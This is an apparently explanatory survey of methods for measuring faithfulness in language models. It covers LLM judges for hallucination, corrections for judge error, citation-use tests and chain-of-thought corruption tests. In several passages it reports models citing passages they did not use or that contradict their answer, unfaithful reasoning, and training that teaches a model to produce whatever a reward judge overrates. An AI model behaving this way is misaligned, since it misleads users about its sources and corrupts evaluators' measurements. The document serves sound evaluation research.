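A judge's prompt can also lead it to apply the wrong standard. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks that compare a model's answer with a short reference answer. If the reference is just "Canberra" and a model answers, "Canberra, where parliament has met since 1927," the answer is correct but unfaithful to the reference. Many benchmarks use "hallucination" for both unfaithful and incorrect answers.

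Human annotators labelled 900 answers from three small open models for correctness. Two annotators who labelled the same 300 answers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81. Seven LLM judges then labelled all 900 answers twice, prompted once to judge faithfulness to the reference and once to judge correctness.

GPT-5.4 showed the largest difference between the two prompts. On the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, with the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 144 of the 147 answers that people had marked correct. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.02, which is barely better than chance agreement. With the correctness prompt, it flagged 40 of the 147, and its kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa on the same answers rose only from 0.69 to 0.71, apparently because it already applied the faithfulness prompt more leniently. A strong judge may therefore apply an ambiguous instruction in a way its user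 did not intend.

Two further checks support this explanation. The correctness prompt was also more detailed than the faithfulness prompt, so the researchers tested GPT-5-mini with a detailed faithfulness prompt and a brief correctness prompt. Changing the standard made a detectable difference, but adding detail did not. When they removed the extra information from a set of answers, the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 53% to 23%.

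The better prompt did not help every judge. With that prompt, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, became too lenient and missed 117 of the 153 wrong answers from Mistral-7B.

These count as errors only because the human labels were for correctness. An evaluator checking a summary of a supplied document may want the stricter standard. Valjakka and colleagues accept this, and they left comparison with human labels for faithfulness to later work. Someone who reads "hallucination rate" on a leaderboard needs to find out whether the judge assessed correctness or faithfulness to the source.

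### Correcting an error rate for the judge's mistakes

Even with the right prompt, a judge misses some unfaithful outputs and flags some faithful ones. If an evaluator knows how often it makes each mistake, simple algebra can correct the overall rate. The share of outputs that the judge flags combines correct flags and false alarms:

Flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

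Solving for the true rate gives:

True rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of outputs as unfaithful. The true rate is then (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 93 would be unfaithful. The judge would flag about 75 of those, along with about 45 of the 907 faithful ones. More than a third of the 120 flags would be false alarms, and the flagged rate is higher than the true rate because these false alarms outnumber the 18 or so unfaithful outputs the judge missed.

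The correction gives a better estimate of the overall rate, but it can't identify which flags are wrong. It also rests on several assumptions:

- The human labels used to measure the judge are correct and apply the intended standard.
- The judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new outputs as on the labelled ones.
- Both sets use the same unit, so error rates for single claims don't apply to whole answers.
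- Sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, which means that the judge does better than chance.

The estimate is also very sensitive to specificity when errors are rare. If the evaluator measured specificity on only 100 faithful outputs and the judge passed 95 of them, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Reporting a figure as precise as 9.3% requires far more than 100 labelled examples.

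The second assumption often fails when an evaluator compares models. Valjakka and colleagues published error counts that let us calculate how one judge, GPT-5-mini with the correctness prompt, performed on each model's answers to the same questions. Its sensitivity was 82% to 84% on every model, but its specificity was 94% on Gemma-2-9B, 91% on Llama-3-8B, and 78% on Mistral-7B.

Correcting a judge's results with error rates measured on another model's answers can make the estimate worse than no correction. The judge flagged 53.7% of Mistral's answers, and people marked 51.0% as wrong. Correcting the judge's figure using its error rates on Gemma's answers would give 63%. A fair comparison therefore needs a labelled sample from every model. Comparing a model before and after training also needs a labelled sample from each version, because training can change the kinds of mistakes a model makes.

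### Crediting a method only for what copying can't explain

Even with a perfect judge, any method that makes a model copy more from its source will probably raise its faithfulness score, because a model that quotes word for word will rarely misstate the source. The gain in faithfulness is real, but it is not progress for someone who wants a short summary in new words.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed measuring *effective faithfulness*, how much more faithful a system is than a control system that copies the same amount. They split the training examples into four groups by how much each reference summary copied from its article, then trained a separate copy of the same model on each group, with no other attempt to improve faithfulness. Annotators judged every system's outputs on 200 articles, with three judgements per summary.

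On Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, the control trained on the least extractive examples took 50% of its words from the article, and annotators judged its headlines faithful 72% of the time. The control trained on the most extractive examples took 87% of its words from the article and reached 89%. Plotting all four controls gives a trade-off curve, and only a method's distance above that curve counts as a gain.

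The researchers tested two published methods. Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model finds especially hard to predict. The other method uses DAE to find which words of the training summaries the source supports, and trains the model only on those. The table estimates the curve by drawing a straight line between the nearest controls:

| System on Gigaword | Words from the article | Judged faithful | Control at the same level | Difference in points |
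|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Training with DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Both published methods beat ordinary training but not the controls, so a paper that reported only the comparison with ordinary training could have claimed a success. On Wikihow, a dataset of how-to instructions, Loss Truncation again fell below the curve, while training with DAE scored above it.

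The Gigaword figures support a narrower claim than Ladhak and colleagues' conclusion that most of the improvement came from copying. Loss Truncation raised copying by 3.4 points, which accounts for only about 0.6 points of faithfulness on that part of the curve, but its faithfulness score rose by 3.8. Most of the gain came from closing the gap between ordinary training and the controls, which had the advantage of more uniform training examples. The gaps between the published methods and the curve are also small. Loss Truncation fell short of the curve by 0.6 points, or about four of the 600 judgements. The test does show that a developer could have done at least as well on Gigaword by choosing more extractive training examples.

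The selector in the last row is the researchers' own method. It takes a summary from each of the four controls, scores them with a version of FactCC trained on the human judgements, and picks the least extractive one that passes. It beat the curve on both datasets but left room for improvement. An ideal selector with access to the human judgements reached 98% on Gigaword while copying less than the ordinary model did. This suggests that the model could often write a faithful headline in its own words, but that such headlines were hard to identify.

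This approach needs training data that varies widely in how much it copies, and a model that the evaluator can retrain. For a closed model, prompts could produce the controls instead. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) did something similar by having GPT-4 answer questions with direct quotations and then rewrite the answers more and more freely. Human raters found the freer answers up to 200% more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50%. For the freest version, they also told the model to add information, so rewording may not account for the whole fall.

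### The reply from lookahead decoding

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) responded to the concern about copying with their own measurements in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*. Their method, called *lookahead*, changes how a model picks its next word without changing the model. For each candidate word, the system drafts the rest of the summary, scores the complete draft for faithfulness, and favours words that lead to higher-scoring drafts.

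On 200 news articles, people rated 43.5% of the ordinary summaries and 56.5% of the lookahead summaries as free of factual errors, a relative increase of 29.89%. A measure of abstractiveness, or how far the wording departs from the source, fell by 7.27%. Wan and colleagues argue that the gain is too large for copying to explain, since it is four times the drop in abstractiveness.

The ratio alone doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from copying, because the two percentages are on different scales and only a control curve shows how much a given amount of copying raises faithfulness. The Gigaword controls offer a rough comparison. In them, faithfulness rose by at most about 0.5% for each 1% fall in the share of new words, compared with about 4% for lookahead. The datasets, models, and measures of copying differ, and a large relative gain is easier from a low starting point. Even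 so, copying probably explains only a small part of lookahead's improvement.

Vagueness is also an unlikely explanation, because raters found the lookahead summaries the most informative of the five kinds they compared. On a second dataset, where 98% of the ordinary summaries were already free of errors, the lookahead summaries reached 98.5%, a difference of one summary in 200.

### When the same judge gives the reward and the score

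Lookahead uses a faithfulness metric to choose words, so a higher score on that metric would prove little. Wan and colleagues also tried a simpler method, *ranking*, which generates ten summaries and keeps the one with the best combined score from four metrics. Those four metrics then appeared among the final results. FactCC was one of them, and its scores on the news articles can be set beside the human ratings:

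| Method | FactCC score | Rated free of factual errors by people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 23.0 | 43.5% |
| Ranking, which used FactCC | 40.1 | 49.5% |
| Lookahead, which did not | 23.4 | 56.5% |

Ranking greatly improved FactCC scores and lookahead barely changed them, but human raters judged lookahead's summaries more faithful. The human ratings differ by only 14 of 200 summaries, but they show nothing like ranking's large advantage on FactCC. A system that chooses outputs by a metric selects both faithful outputs and ones the metric overrates. Lookahead also reduced the error rate measured by DAE from 63.5% to 50.0%. Because lookahead did not use DAE, this is better evidence of a real gain than any improvement on the metric that guided the method.

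The same risk applies when developers train a model on outputs that a metric has chosen. Wan and colleagues trained a model on summaries picked by ranking, used it to produce new summaries for the next model, and repeated this for five rounds. Between the first round and the fifth, the error rate measured by DAE fell from 58.8% to 45.9%. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference summaries, also fell, from 36.6 to 33.6. This second drop could mean that the summaries got worse, or that they became more faithful, because many references in this dataset contain unsupported claims and a more faithful summary should match them less. Only people, or a judge with no role in the selection, could determine which explanation is right.

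*Beyond Correctness* (2025) and *CRAFT* (2026) reward faithfulness when training models for retrieval-based answering. Such training can teach a model to produce whatever the reward judge overrates, such as stock phrases and extra quotations. Evaluators should therefore confirm any gain in that judge's scores with a different judge, ideally one built on another model and checked against human labels on the trained model's answers. They should also compare the amount of copying and the number of claims per answer before and after training.

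Accuracy needs its own score, because increasing faithfulness can reduce accuracy. Suppose a system retrieves documents for 100 questions, and the documents support the right answer to 80 and a wrong answer to the other 20. A model that always follows the documents is faithful on all 100 questions and correct on 80. Another model follows the documents on the first 80 questions but answers the other 20 from memory and gets half of them right, so it is faithful on 80 questions and correct on 90. Rewarding faithfulness would make the second model behave more like the first. A law firm may want this from a tool that summarises its own files, but a general question-answering service would give ten more wrong answers per hundred questions.

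## Testing whether a cited source was actually used

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the benchmark that provides the standard measures of whether cited passages support an answer. ALCE treats each sentence as one statement, allows up to three cited passages per statement, and uses an entailment model to test whether those passages support it.

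*Citation recall* is the share of sentences whose cited passages, read together, fully support them. A sentence without a citation scores 0. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are relevant and belong to a supported sentence. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without that passage.

Suppose a search returns three passages about the museum. Passage A gives the hours, B gives the prices, and C covers the museum's history. The model writes three sentences:

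| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is open from 10 to 5, and adults pay 8 euros. | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| Children under 12 enter free. | B, C | 1 | B: 1, C: 0 |
| The ticket includes an audio guide. | B | 0 | B: 0 |

Recall is 2/3 (67%) and precision is 3/5 (60%). A and B each cover only half of the first sentence, but both count because the sentence needs both.

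The precision rule can penalise a sensible citation. If a passage D gave both the hours and the prices, and the first sentence cited D and A, then A would score 0 because D alone supports the sentence. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a case like this from ALCE's data. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the flaw. Their recall measure agreed with human labels better (kappa of 0.70) than their precision measure did (0.53).

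A bigger limitation is that a cited passage can fully support a sentence even if the model didn't use it to write that sentence. In one of their baselines, ChatGPT answered questions with no passages in its prompt, and a retriever then attached the closest matching passage to each sentence. On one set of factual questions, these answers had a citation recall of 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model had the passages from the start. If citation recall measured whether the model used its sources, the lower score should arguably have been zero.

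### Germany's capital and the planted phrase

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites two documents. The first states that Berlin is the capital, and the second says only that Berlin has the best night-life.

The citation of the first document is faithful if the model took its answer from that document. If the model already knew the answer and then found a document that agreed, the citation is correct but post-rationalised, though the output reads the same in both cases. The citation of the second document is wrong, and could arise if the model knew the answer and cited any document containing the word "Berlin".

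Since the text can't show whether the model used a cited source, Wallat and colleagues list conditions that a faithful citation should meet. Changing the relevant information in the cited document should change the answer, or make the model rely on other evidence or its memory. Adding irrelevant material should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

Their experiment tests the second condition. Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer trained to give cited answers, answered real search queries from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and ran the model again. The original phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. Among those, the model cited the doctored document for the phrase at these rates:

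- 12% (116 of 936) when the document was a random one
- 57% when the model had predicted that the document was relevant but had not cited it
- 55% when the model had already cited the document for something else

The 57% figure comes from one model's response to doctored documents, in the condition with the highest rate. It doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, but *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats it as if up to 57% of citations in current systems were post-rationalised.

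Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control run without the planted phrase. When they planted the phrase in a retrieved but uncited passage, the citation moved to that passage for 14.0% of claims on the same set of search queries, but for 2.9% on a set drawn from web text.

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers selected these passages because the answer already cited them, so if any citation counts, the rate was 100% without the planted phrase. With the phrase it was 79% to 90%, which could be mistaken for a large effect of planting if there were no control. When only citations for the same claim count, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the same statement, so this problem may not affect their 55%.

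A model told to answer only from the passages might also reasonably move its citation to the doctored passage, because that passage now contains the phrase. Khan and Bhuyan raise this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies. Even if matching words determined the citation, the model may still have gotten the answer from the original document. To learn where an answer came from, an experimenter has to change the documents and see whether the answer changes.

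### Removing passages

The simplest such test removes the cited passage and runs the model again:

Effect of a passage = *p*(claim, all passages) − *p*(claim, all passages except this one)

If the model states the 8-euro price with probability 0.95 when it has the notice and 0.30 when it doesn't, the notice has an effect of 0.65. *ProvenAI* (2026) uses a version of this test that removes each document and records whether the answer or its citations change. It scores this separately from whether the citations match the expected documents.

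Removal fails when passages are redundant. If the museum's web page also gives the price, deleting the notice might change nothing, even if the model had read the price there. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead estimate each source's contribution from many random removals:

1. Split the supplied text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep or drop each source at random, and calculate the probability that the model would write its original statement from what is left. Repeat this many times.
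3. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which sources remained.

With *d* sources, the linear model is:

logit *p* ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*v*<sub>d</sub>

Here *v*₁ is 1 if the first source stayed and 0 if it was dropped, and *w*₁ is that source's score. The logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), turns a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit, which is easier for a linear model to predict. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most of the scores to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

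This helps when sources are redundant. Suppose *p* is 0.95 if either the notice or the web page is present and 0.05 if both are missing, which gives logits of 2.94 and −2.94. Removing one source at a time gives each an effect of zero, but random removal sometimes removes both. Across the random runs, the average logit is 2.94 with the notice and 0 without it, so the notice gets a weight of 2.94 before LASSO shrinks it. The web page gets the same weight. The advantage shrinks as the number of copies grows. With five copies of the price, all five would be missing in only one run in 32, and each copy's weight would fall to about 0.37.

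ContextCite can also point to a source that the model misread. If the model changes "under 12" to "under 14", no passage supports the claim, but the line about children should still get a high weight. In tests on two small models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite with 32 removals consistently matched or beat simpler methods, including attention weights and removing one source at a time. Attention weights did nearly as well on one model but poorly on the other. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) later combined attention with the same kind of linear model.

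These tests check how well the scores predict the effect of removing text. They can't show that the model didn't use a passage, because the model may have learned the same fact in training. If it learned the museum's price, it can answer "8 euros" with every passage removed, whether or not it used the notice when the notice was there. The learned fact is another redundant source, which the experimenter can't remove.

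### Contradicting what the model knows

One way to test whether a model used a cited passage is to make the passage contradict what the model remembers. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) look for a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages. They replace it throughout the passages with a false value and ask the question again. If the new answer gives the false value, the model followed the passages, and if it gives the original value, the model answered from memory. They discard answers that give neither value and skip questions that already mention the original one.

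On 800 factual questions per model, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest, with 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory cited a passage, even though the cited passages now gave a different value. Answers that followed the passages carried citations at about the same rate.

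Small details of the editing had a large effect on the results. An early version of the test left passage titles unchanged, so a passage might have the title "2016 Summer Olympics" while its text said 2029. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory. Fixing this error roughly halved the measured rates.

Larger changes to dates also raised the memory rate for Qwen2.5-7B, from 4.6% when dates moved by 2 to 5 years to 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model may reject an absurd passage but still rely on a plausible one, so a test with absurd edits will exaggerate how often it ignores its sources.

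Some answers fit neither category. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B reported the passage's value, gave another from memory, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. The 13.3% rate counts these answers as following the passages. Without them, the rate would be 20%, or 56 answers from memory out of 280. An evaluator should report such answers separately, because the model clearly read the passage and was right to flag it, which is what a user would want.

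Human labels didn't resolve this. Three annotators judged 120 of this model's answers without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label for 83% of the answers. In 15 of the 20 disagreements, the model had followed the passage but included an objection to it, and the annotators attributed the answer to memory.

Even when the edits are plausible, the replacement test shows only whether the model follows the passage or its memory when the two conflict. In ordinary use they usually agree, and either might be enough to produce the answer, so the answer may have no single source.

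Abbas and colleagues also tested whether methods that need less computation could detect answers that came from memory. Entailment models did no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.55. The researchers attribute this to the model choosing a citation that agrees with its answer when it answers from memory. That is a good reason to expect support checks to fail on ordinary documents, but it doesn't explain this result, because the edits had removed the claimed value from every passage and a good support checker should have noticed the mismatch.

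ContextCite, tested on Qwen2.5-7B, also performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. The best methods compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the point where the disputed value appears, and averaged an AUROC of about 0.79. But they mostly detect whether the model can recall a fact, not whether it used that fact in its answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without the passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the edited passage on 191 of them. On those 220 claims, the AUROC was only 0.65. At best, 45% of the detector's flags were correct, so flagging answers would mislead users more often than help them.

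### Measurements on search assistants

Fan and colleagues tested models with web search, which is close to ordinary use, but they measured whether the cited sources supported the models' claims, not whether the models had used them. On research questions, search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims that went beyond the cited source from 83.9% to 29.5%, and helped GPT-5.2 much less. This may be partly because Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that it could not open.

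Fan and colleagues treat a retrievable source with a verifiable quotation as evidence that the model drew on that document. Their test doesn't justify this inference, because in the ALCE experiment ChatGPT answered from memory and its answers still ended up with supporting passages that had not influenced them.

A 2024 study of Google Gemini by Worledge and colleagues has the same limit. Human raters found that Gemini properly cited only 15.0% of its sentences. The citations came from its "Double-check response" feature, which users apply to a finished answer, so even a perfect score would have shown only that Gemini could find support for an answer after writing it.

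Khan and Bhuyan tested source use in three open-weight search agents that developers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably better than the original model at resisting the planted phrase, and one was 3 points worse on the web-text questions. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more. However, the researchers turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages, so the results may not apply to agents that choose their own evidence.

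Testing whether a commercial assistant used a source is harder. ContextCite needs the probabilities a model assigns to its words, and Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models do not expose these in the form such methods need. The replacement test needs only the answers, so an evaluator could paste edited documents into a closed assistant and ask for citations. To test pages the assistant finds itself, the evaluator would need to control what its search tool returns.

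## Altering the written reasoning and watching the answer

To test whether an answer depends on the chain of thought (CoT), researchers cut, alter, or replace the CoT, ask for the answer again, and record whether it changes. They test whether an answer depends on a cited passage in much the same way. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known versions of these *corruption tests* in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 CoTs per question. The model is long out of date, but later work still builds on the tests.

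### Four ways to alter a CoT

Suppose three adults and two young children plan to visit the museum on two days. A model answers "48 euros" after writing this CoT:

1. Three adults at 8 euros each pay 24 euros.
2. Both children are under 12, so they enter free.
3. One visit therefore costs 24 euros.
4. Two visits cost 48 euros.

| Test | What the experimenter changes | What should happen if the model relies on what the steps say | What the experimenter records |
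|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the CoT after a given step and asks for the answer | The answer often differs until the late steps are present | How often the answer matches the original |
| Adding mistakes | Puts an error in one step and lets the model continue from there | The answer follows the error | How often the answer matches the original |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the opening steps and lets the model finish | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy |
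| Filler tokens | Replaces the CoT with rows of dots | Accuracy falls to its level without a CoT | Accuracy |

Early answering and adding mistakes both test for post-hoc rationalisation. If the model's answer was already fixed at 48 euros before it wrote anything, it should still answer 48 when step 1 is changed to give the adults' total as 28.

Paraphrasing the reasoning tests whether its wording carries information that a reader can't see. The paraphrasing model isn't given the question, so it can't work out the answer itself. It rewords only the opening steps because the last ones usually state the answer, and any paraphrase of them would too.

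The filler test checks whether a model benefits just from having more text to process, since each extra token gives it more computation before it answers. In the 2023 results, paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy and filler didn't raise it. So where the CoT helped that model, neither its exact phrasing nor its length seems to explain why.

In one example of a planted mistake, the question stated that 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four, then asked what share of the population has at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. After the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the CoT, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The test counted this as a changed answer. But 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is, so if the model had followed the same error and then picked the nearest option, it would have kept its original answer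 and the test would have counted it as ignoring the CoT.

### The area over the curve

Early answering produces a curve showing how often the model gives its original answer as it sees more of the CoT. Lanham and colleagues summarise the curve by the area over it (AOC). They describe the calculation in words, but if straight lines join the points, it can be written for a CoT with *n* steps as:

AOC = 1 − (1/*n*) × [(*s*₀ + *s*₁)/2 + (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 + … + (*s*<sub>n−1</sub> + *s*<sub>n</sub>)/2]

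Here *s*<sub>k</sub> is the share of runs that give the original answer when the model is given only the first *k* steps. In the museum case, say the model answers "48 euros" in 40% of runs with no steps, 50% with one step, 60% with two, 90% with three, and 100% with all four. The averages of neighbouring points are 0.45, 0.55, 0.75, and 0.95. Their mean is 0.675, so the AOC is 0.325.

A higher AOC means the answer depended more on the later steps. For a whole task, Lanham and colleagues average the AOCs for each CoT length, weighted by how common that length is. If 60% of a task's CoTs have four steps and an AOC of 0.325, and the rest have five steps and an AOC of 0.20, the task's AOC is 0.6 × 0.325 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.275.

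The scale doesn't run all the way to 1. The complete CoT always matches itself, so with this formula a four-step CoT can score at most 0.875. Guessing lowers the limit further. A model that picks at random among five options until it sees the last step will match its final answer 20% of the time, which gives an AOC of 0.70. The scores for the eight tasks should be read with that in mind:

| Task | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes |
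|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

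On LogiQA, the CoT often changed the model's answer but improved accuracy by only one point, so a CoT can influence answers without making them better. A more troubling pattern in the table is that the AOC falls almost steadily as accuracy without a CoT rises. The score may mostly reflect how easy the questions were for the model.

### From changed answers to changed probabilities

In Zaman and Srivastava's version of the filler test, a CoT scores 1 if replacing all of it with a single "..." changes the answer, and 0 if it doesn't. They avoid long rows of dots because non-repeating filler gave more reliable measurements in their earlier work. Because the score is yes-or-no, it doesn't measure how close the answer came to changing.

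Suppose the dots lower the probability of "48 euros" from 0.95 to 0.55. The most likely answer is still 48, so the CoT scores 0 despite a large effect. On another question with two options, the probability might fall only from 0.51 to 0.49, but this changes the most likely answer, so the CoT scores 1. Recording the change in probability instead gives 0.40 and 0.02, which better reflects how much the dots affected each answer.

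Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, refine this idea with a score for each step, called normalised logit difference decay (NLDD). "Logit" here means the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. They alter one step, delete all the later ones, and measure how far the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival shrinks:

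Margin = (highest logit of a correct answer − highest logit of any other token) / *S*

NLDD = 100 × (original margin − margin after the edit) / |original margin|

*S* is the typical spread of the model's logits. If *S* is 2 and the logits are 18 for the correct answer and 12 for its rival, the margin is 3. If the edit changes the logits to 15 and 13.5, the margin drops to 0.75 and the NLDD is 75. A score above 100 means that the rival has the higher logit after the edit, and a negative score means that the edit made the model more confident in the correct answer.

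*S* is a single constant for each model, so it cancels out of the NLDD. Doubling it in the example would halve both margins and leave the score at 75. Ye and colleagues present *S* as the part that makes different models comparable, but any comparability comes from dividing by the original margin. Because of that division, a model that starts with a tiny margin can get an enormous score from a small change.

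They tested three open models on 100 questions per task and kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly. GSM8K contains school maths problems, where an edit might change "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". PrOntoQA tests logic with invented categories, where an edit might change "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus".

| Model | NLDD on GSM8K | NLDD on PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|
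| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

All three models had at least 99% accuracy on both tasks, so the score measures something that accuracy misses. It is less clear what it measures in Gemma. Ye and colleagues interpret the negative score as a sign that Gemma's CoT was post-hoc rationalisation with no effect on the answer, but a CoT with no effect would score about zero. Gemma's lead for the correct answer grew by half after the edits, so it must have been responding to the text somehow. The edits could have caused this, for instance if inserting "no" pushes a model towards "false" on questions where "false" is correct.

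Deleting the later steps also makes the scores ambiguous. The researchers acknowledge that a low score for step 3 could mean either that the model didn't rely on step 3 or that steps 1 and 2 were already enough. A high score may mean only that the model needed the deleted steps. Comparing the edited CoT with the original CoT, cut off at the same step, would separate the effect of the error from the effect of the missing text.

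Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon", the step with the highest NLDD, after which further steps matter little or even hurt. They say it consistently falls 70% to 85% of the way through a CoT and suggest that developers could cut the steps after it. However, the step numbers they report place it anywhere from 63% to 100% of the way through. For two of the three models on PrOntoQA, the most influential step was the last one, so there were no later steps to cut.

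### When the answer stays the same

An answer that survives damage to the CoT doesn't show that the CoT was unfaithful, though all these tests encourage that inference. A model asked for the price of one adult ticket can read "8 euros" straight from the notice, and it will give the same answer whatever an experimenter does to its CoT. The CoT might still accurately describe what the model did, which was to look up the adult price. In mediation terms, the direct effect is enough to produce the answer, so removing the mediated effect doesn't change it.

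Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that reasoning which isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful. They argue that a CoT which changes the answer has fewer ways to be unfaithful, so an unchanged answer removes one reason for trusting the CoT. That inference is sensible, but it is much weaker than concluding that the CoT is unfaithful.

A model may also correct a planted mistake. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, changed numbers in correct CoTs for maths word problems and let each model continue. In one problem, a farm has 10 acres that each produce 5 tons of grapes. After the researchers changed the 5 to a 7 in the CoT, GPT-4 continued with "10 acres * 5 tons/acre = 50 tons" and reached the right answer.

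People then read every repaired CoT. They labelled a repair faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation, or gave the correct value immediately afterwards. They labelled it unfaithful if the right answer appeared with no visible justification. These are the results on one set of problems when the researchers raised a number by 1:

| Model | Reached the right answer anyway | With a visible repair | Without one |
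|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77% | 72% | 5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 5% | 63% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46% | 7% | 39% |

The adding-mistakes test uses only the first column of figures, and by that measure GPT-4 ignored its CoT most often. But GPT-4 usually showed its correction, while Claude 3 Opus hardly ever did. All three models are now old, so the figures are useful mainly as a warning about the method. An evaluator who plants mistakes should read the continuation and count visible corrections separately. Otherwise a model can get a worse score for catching an error and explaining the fix, and training on that score might teach it to stop doing so.

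The size and location of the error matter too. Raising a number by 101 instead of 1 increased GPT-4's recovery rate on the same set from 77% to 100%. Across four sets of problems, GPT-4 recovered from at least 95% of errors in numbers whose correct values appeared earlier in the text. When the researchers planted the same wrong result in two places, it recovered only 26% to 54% of the time. Two evaluators could therefore get very different scores for the same model by planting different mistakes.

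### Why accurate models look unfaithful

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, which takes less computation. They treated frequent agreement as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. By this measure, a model with 13 billion parameters was more faithful than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks. They suggested that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

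Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with three families of open models and found some of the same patterns. Larger Llama 2 models kept their answers more often, and in the Pythia family the smallest and largest models looked less faithful than those in between.

The smallest Pythia models had a simple reason for keeping their answers. They couldn't do the tasks, so they tended to favour particular letters, and a model that always answers "A" gives the same answer with or without a CoT. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured how often each model chose the same letter again without a CoT:

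Normalised unfaithfulness = share of answers unchanged by the CoT / share of letters unchanged by shuffling

Two models that both keep 90% of their answers when they write a CoT have the same original score, but their normalised scores can differ. A weak model that also keeps the same letter 90% of the time after the options are shuffled has a normalised score of 0.90 / 0.90 = 1. A model that knows the answers follows them to their new positions. With four options, it lands on the same letter about 25% of the time, so its normalised score is 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6.

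The correction also showed that the score closely follows accuracy. A straight line relating accuracy to unfaithfulness explained almost none of the variation between results before the correction (R² = 0.025) and most of it afterwards (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues took this correlation as a reason to doubt the metric, not as evidence that accurate models reason less faithfully.

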